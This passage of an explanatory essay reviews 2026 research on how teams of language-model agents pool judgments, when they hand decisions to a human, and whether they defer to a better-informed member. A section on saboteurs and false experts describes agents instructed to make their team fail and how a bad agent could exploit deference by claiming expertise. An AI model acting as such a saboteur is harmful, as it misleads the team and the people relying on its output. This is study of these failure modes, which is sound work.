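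With a discount of 0.65, the team's credence in the patch would be 0.84 instead of 0.93, still high enough to deploy. In the earlier overlap formula, this discount is equivalent to multiplying the average log-odds by 1.3, where 1 would mean that the agents share all their evidence and 2 that they share none. The discount also corrects for other causes of overconfidence, such as keeping an agent's second answer only when its confidence has risen, so it doesn't measure overlap alone. But it is some of the most direct evidence available that language-model teams should discount the result when they multiply their odds.

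### When to act and when to hand over

AI agents can agree after a debate and still be wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions, and on 24% of those, all three ended up choosing the same wrong answer. Stronger models have since replaced these three, but a team that acts whenever its members agree would still act on their shared mistakes.

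Wang and colleagues' system uses a method called conformal prediction to decide when to act:

1. Each model states a probability for every option, and the system takes the simple average.
2. On a separate set of questions with known answers, the system finds a cutoff that the right answer's average probability reaches about 95% of the time.
3. For a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the cutoff.
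4. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it hands them to a person. If none remains, a person reviews the whole case.

The remaining options are guaranteed to include the right answer at least 95% of the time if the new questions resemble the earlier ones. The agents don't have to be calibrated or independent. In the tests, the actual rate ranged from 93.0% to 97.6%. The guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of the system's actions are right. It also applies only if the team fixes the number of rounds in advance, so it doesn't cover the policy in the next table, which stops as soon as one option remains.

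| Subject | Share of questions handed over | Accuracy when the system acted | Accuracy when the team acted on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.8% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 12.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Engineering | 47.4% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Law | 93.8% | 90.0% | 67.9% |

Across all eight subjects, the system handed over about 37% of the questions. It was more accurate than acting on agreement, mainly because it avoided the harder questions. The accuracy figures exclude questions settled only in the last round.

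With the number of rounds fixed at four, the system would have held back on 82% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also on 32% of the unanimous right ones. In mathematics, it would have held back on only 11% of the wrong ones. A much simpler rule, acting only if the top answer's average probability was at least 0.95, did almost as well, holding back on 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. The conformal method's main advantages are its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer.

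The method also ignores how much harm different mistakes would do. Suppose the cutoff for the patch is 0.30. The average probabilities are 0.775 for "safe" and 0.225 for "faulty", so the system keeps only "safe" and deploys the patch. But deploying when the probability of "safe" is 0.775 loses 0.125 on average.

If the team trusts its pooled credence, it can decide whether to hand a patch to a reviewer by comparing the value of a review with the penalty for requesting one. Suppose the reviewer can always tell whether a patch is safe. When the credence p is below 0.8, the team would otherwise wait, so a review is worth p, the chance of finding a safe patch that the team would have missed. When p is above 0.8, the team would otherwise deploy, so a review is worth 4(1 − p), the expected loss it prevents. The team should therefore request a review at p = 0.775 if the penalty is less than 0.775,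 and at p = 0.93 only if the penalty is less than 0.28.

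## Experiments on whether AI teams follow their best-informed member

If B has seen all of A's evidence and more, the team should adopt B's probability of 0.85 instead of averaging it with A's. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of language models defer this way when one member knows much more than the rest.

Each team had four members. They answered alone, shared their answers, and discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each member then gave a final answer, and a majority vote decided the team's answer.

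### Ranking survival equipment

Two of the tasks come from research on human teams. The team is told that it has crash-landed on the moon or escaped a burning yacht, and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. NASA supplied the correct ranking for the moon task, and the US Coast Guard supplied the one for the yacht task. In a third task, the team ranks four candidates for student body president, and the facts that all members know point to the wrong order.

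The researchers created an expert by giving one agent the official reasoning about every item, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. Each team's agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. A ranking's error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position.

| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
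|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A team might do worse than its expert because it can't tell who the expert is, or because it can tell but doesn't follow the expert. Telling the team who the expert is solves only the first problem, so any remaining shortfall comes from the second. This made almost no difference on the two survival tasks. It helped more on the student election task, where failing to recognise the expert evidently mattered too.

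Teams of four experts did about as well as a single expert, so discussion alone doesn't explain the shortfall. It occurred even though the team had explicit instructions to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for clearly stated reasons, and avoid compromising or averaging.

Pappu and colleagues summarize the results with a relative synergy gap. For rankings, this is the team's extra error as a percentage of the expert's error. With the expert named, it averaged 82% for the moon landing, 59% for the yacht fire and 74% for the student election. (These figures don't exactly match the average errors, apparently because the researchers calculated a gap for each run first.)

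In another version, the researchers divided the expert information among all four members and told the team who knew about what. The gaps were 110%, 42% and 17%. But this time the researchers compared the team with a single agent that had all the information, so the gaps measure how well the team combined its members' knowledge, not whether it deferred to anyone.

### Benchmark questions

The researchers also tested teams of four different models on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since overtaken. On these tasks the expert changes from problem to problem, because it is defined as a model that answered the problem correctly on its own or, if none did, the model with the best overall score.

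The relative synergy gap is therefore the team's shortfall from a perfect selector, which gets a problem right whenever at least one member does.

| Accuracy | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | Perfect selector | Gap, not named | Gap, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
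| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% | 20.3% | 5.1% |

Pappu and colleagues' figures show a loss of 6.3% to 41.1% for teams that don't know who the expert is, although the researchers present this range as the loss even for teams that do know. When they named the expert, the loss fell to between 3.7% and 24.2%, and the teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, the researchers named the expert in just one sentence, which called an agent "the relative expert on this topic".

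The survival rankings are therefore the main evidence for the claim that teams can identify their expert but don't follow it. On three of the benchmarks, naming the expert closed more than half the gap.

Telling these teams which member was the expert also gave them help that a real team wouldn't have, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert. The SimpleQA prompt even stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

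The perfect selector is also a very demanding standard. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 68% of the time, so some of the "expertise" that teams failed to use may have been luck. The best single model is a fairer comparison for a team without an answer key. Teams with no named expert scored at most two points below it on four benchmarks, a gap that could easily be chance with only 100 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored twice as high after discussion as it did with a simple vote, and almost matched GPT-5, so the weaker models must often have given way to a better answer. The exception was MATH-500, where a team of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two old versions of Claude Haiku fell 10.5 points short of its best member.

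### How the expert's advice gets diluted

To see what went wrong in the ranking tasks, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label each turn in about 30 conversations per task, all with a named expert. The labels showed whether non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise, and whether experts held their position or accommodated the others. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of Gemini's labels.

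In one conversation about the moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would land on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid but still proposed eighth place as a compromise.

| Correlation with the team's shortfall | Moon landing | Yacht fire | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts defer | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
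| Non-experts propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert accommodates the others | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Teams that compromised more did worse on two tasks, while none of the correlations for the yacht fire task was statistically significant. Compromise may not have caused all of the difference in performance. A team whose members start further from the expert's view has more to argue about and must improve more to match the expert. The analysis also combined teams running on different models, and one model could be both more inclined to compromise and worse at the task.

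An experiment that changed the prompt gives better evidence that deference helps. An automatic optimizer rewrote the instructions for the moon task until they told agents that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The new wording thus removed two thirds of the shortfall, although Pappu and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt isn't the bottleneck. It did so by making the discussion almost pointless, which is reasonable if the expert really has seen everything.

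Larger teams fell further behind their expert. On the ranking tasks, which used teams of two, four and eight, the correlation between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, whether or not the researchers named the expert. Simple averaging would have the same effect. Suppose B gives the correct probability, 0.85, and every other agent has seen only A's test and gives 0.70. The average is then 0.775 with two agents, 0.74 with four and 0.72 with eight.

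Experts may also give in when others disagree. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, see answers from six simulated peers and then answer again. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer, and 62.9% of the time when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The latter rate ranged from 18% for Gemma-2-9B to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B, so whether a team keeps a lone expert's answer may depend heavily on which model the expert runs on.

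### The comparison with human teams

Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say reliably match their expert's performance once the members know who the expert is. They tested no people themselves, but cite *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002) and two papers by Yetton and Bottger, from 1982 and 1983.

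When nobody names the expert, the contrast between human and AI teams disappears. Pappu and colleagues say that such human teams usually beat their average member but not their best, and the AI teams did at least that well.

The comparison between AI and human teams is loose when someone names the expert. On the benchmarks, the researchers compared AI teams with a perfect selector, whereas the claim about human teams concerns their best member. On the survival tasks, the AI expert had the official reasoning in its prompt, but its teammates were told only that its ranking had been the most accurate, so they couldn't know how large its advantage was. A proper comparison would give human teams the same expert, the same introduction and the same four rounds.

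### Saboteurs and false experts

Reluctance to follow one member can also protect a team from sabotage. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly, but the team's error rose only slightly on both survival tasks. The researchers suggest that compromising reduces a saboteur's influence just as it reduces an expert's.

It is plausible that compromising protects a team from a saboteur, but the test doesn't establish this. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and no team contained both an expert and a saboteur. They also didn't check whether the teams that compromised most were harmed least, which matters because three honest agents can outvote a saboteur without compromising. Most importantly, nobody introduced the saboteur as an expert, which is how a bad agent would exploit a team that had learned to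 defer.

Qu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They gave some simulated peers job titles such as "team leader" or "research director", which had nothing to do with whether their answers were right. With peers split as before, models abandoned 20.6% of their correct answers when one peer had a title, up from 15.6% when none did. They corrected 30.4% of their wrong answers, down slightly from 32.7%. When titled and untitled peers disagreed, models moved towards the titled peers' answer more often as the number of titled peers grew, whether or not that answer was right.

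A persuasive argument can have the same effect even when the agent making it has no title. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that received the right answer from four peers but adopted the wrong answer argued for by a fifth, a larger Qwen model.

Suppose three agents each give the patch a 0.70 probability of working and the named expert gives it 0.85. A team that averages gets 0.74 and waits, so it neither gains nor loses, whether or not the expert is real. A team that follows the expert gains 0.25 on average if the expert is real, but loses 4 if the expert is a saboteur recommending a patch it knows to be faulty. Following the expert is therefore better than averaging only if fewer than one in 17 such recommendations come from a saboteur.

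A team can improve these odds by checking the expert instead of trusting the title. Looking at B's record on past patches would help, though a saboteur could build a good record first. Rerunning B's test is safer because the result doesn't depend on B's honesty.

### Real specialists and role labels

In Qu and colleagues' experiment, titles carried no information. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, varied both the agents' knowledge and their role labels. They connected 48 agents in a network and asked them whether each of 20 medical statements was correct, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". Over ten rounds, each agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their role labels, and then updated its belief.

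Some networks contained only copies of a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Others also included models of the same size with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics.

The general models mostly agreed from the start, even when they had different labels. In the mixed networks, about 70% of agents initially held the most common view, and discussion raised that share by 17 to 19 percentage points. Giving the specialists labels that matched their real training, rather than random ones, had no detectable effect on how far the network moved towards agreement.

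All the statements were medical, so agents that used the labels sensibly should have given more weight to neighbours labelled as physicians when the labels were accurate. But there was little sign that some agents consistently had more influence than others. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 5.75% of the variation in influence with random labels and 2.95% with accurate ones.

This is only indirect evidence about deference, because Savcisens and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, and didn't report whether the medical models in particular gained influence. Their agents also couldn't explain their answers, so a specialist couldn't show why it was right.

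### Numerical estimates and probabilities

These findings may not carry over to a team that needs a probability, because a compromise between two probabilities can be better than either, which usually isn't true of a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found that teams of models that did not discuss their answers did worse than their best member on some tasks and better on others. On mathematics and knowledge questions, the best team of five open models scored 83.2% by voting, compared with 86.8% for its strongest member. Equal votes can therefore make a team less accurate than its expert even when no one has been persuaded to compromise. On rough numerical estimates, averaging the answers of five smaller models on a logarithmic scale gave an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude,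 compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone.

Discussion can improve on such an average. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of three small models from different companies estimate the number of disks in a jar and then talk until they agreed. The squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.195 for the average of the three opening estimates and 0.164 for their agreed figure. Discussion also beat averaging when the models rated scientific papers, looked for sabotage in another agent's work and gave probabilities for World Cup results. Groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from talking.

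So models don't always average their probabilities. But these three models were about equally capable and none had information the others lacked, so the experiment doesn't show whether A would move all the way to 0.85 after learning that B had seen both tests.

### Giving one agent authority

Each named expert in Pappu and colleagues' teams still had only one of the four votes. A team could instead give one agent the power to act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

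In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but meeting both targets was impossible on the data provided. The researchers wanted to know whether a team would make the same trade-off between the two as a single agent.

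The team often did worse than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models. Taken together, the two tasks show that a more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team.

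The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code.

| Sepsis task, all five models | Extra cases caught compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
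| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |

Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix harmful results they found. Having a lead largely corrected this, while the document seems to have made every programmer more cautious. Telling all eight programmers they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, nor did having them review each other's code.

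The experiment shows that responsibility and the power to act can matter even when all the agents are equally capable. It doesn't show that teams will defer to superior knowledge, because the lead knew no more than the others. The explanation is less certain than the effect, because on the news task, testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

For the patch, the equivalent would be to let B decide, but that would also remove the protection against a bad B. The team doesn't have to give authority to the agent with the expertise. It could have A check B's tests and let A block deployment only if a check failed.

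### Teams that learn how to work together

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) looked for a remedy that doesn't require naming an expert. One member of a three-model team studied its earlier discussions, proposed new roles and procedures, and kept those that worked on other practice problems. In one strategy, a member acted as an auditor and brought back well-supported claims that the group had dropped. For each new problem, the team ran up to ten of these strategies, and one member chose among the solutions.

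Across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team scored 66.7%. Its strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given about as much computation as the team. Picking a correct answer whenever any member had found one alone would have scored 59.0%, so the team must have solved some problems that none of its members had solved alone. In one example, o3-mini found the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result.

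The method worked less well on knowledge and logic questions. A different team, trained in the same way, scored 72.8%, while perfect selection would have scored 79.6%. Its discussions produced at least one correct solution to 87.9% of the problems, but the member that chose the final answer often failed to recognise it. Across eight benchmarks, teams tended to gain more over their strongest member where they were better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect (rank correlation 0.90).

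Software teams should have an advantage here, because B doesn't have to persuade A that B is the expert if B can send a test for A to run.
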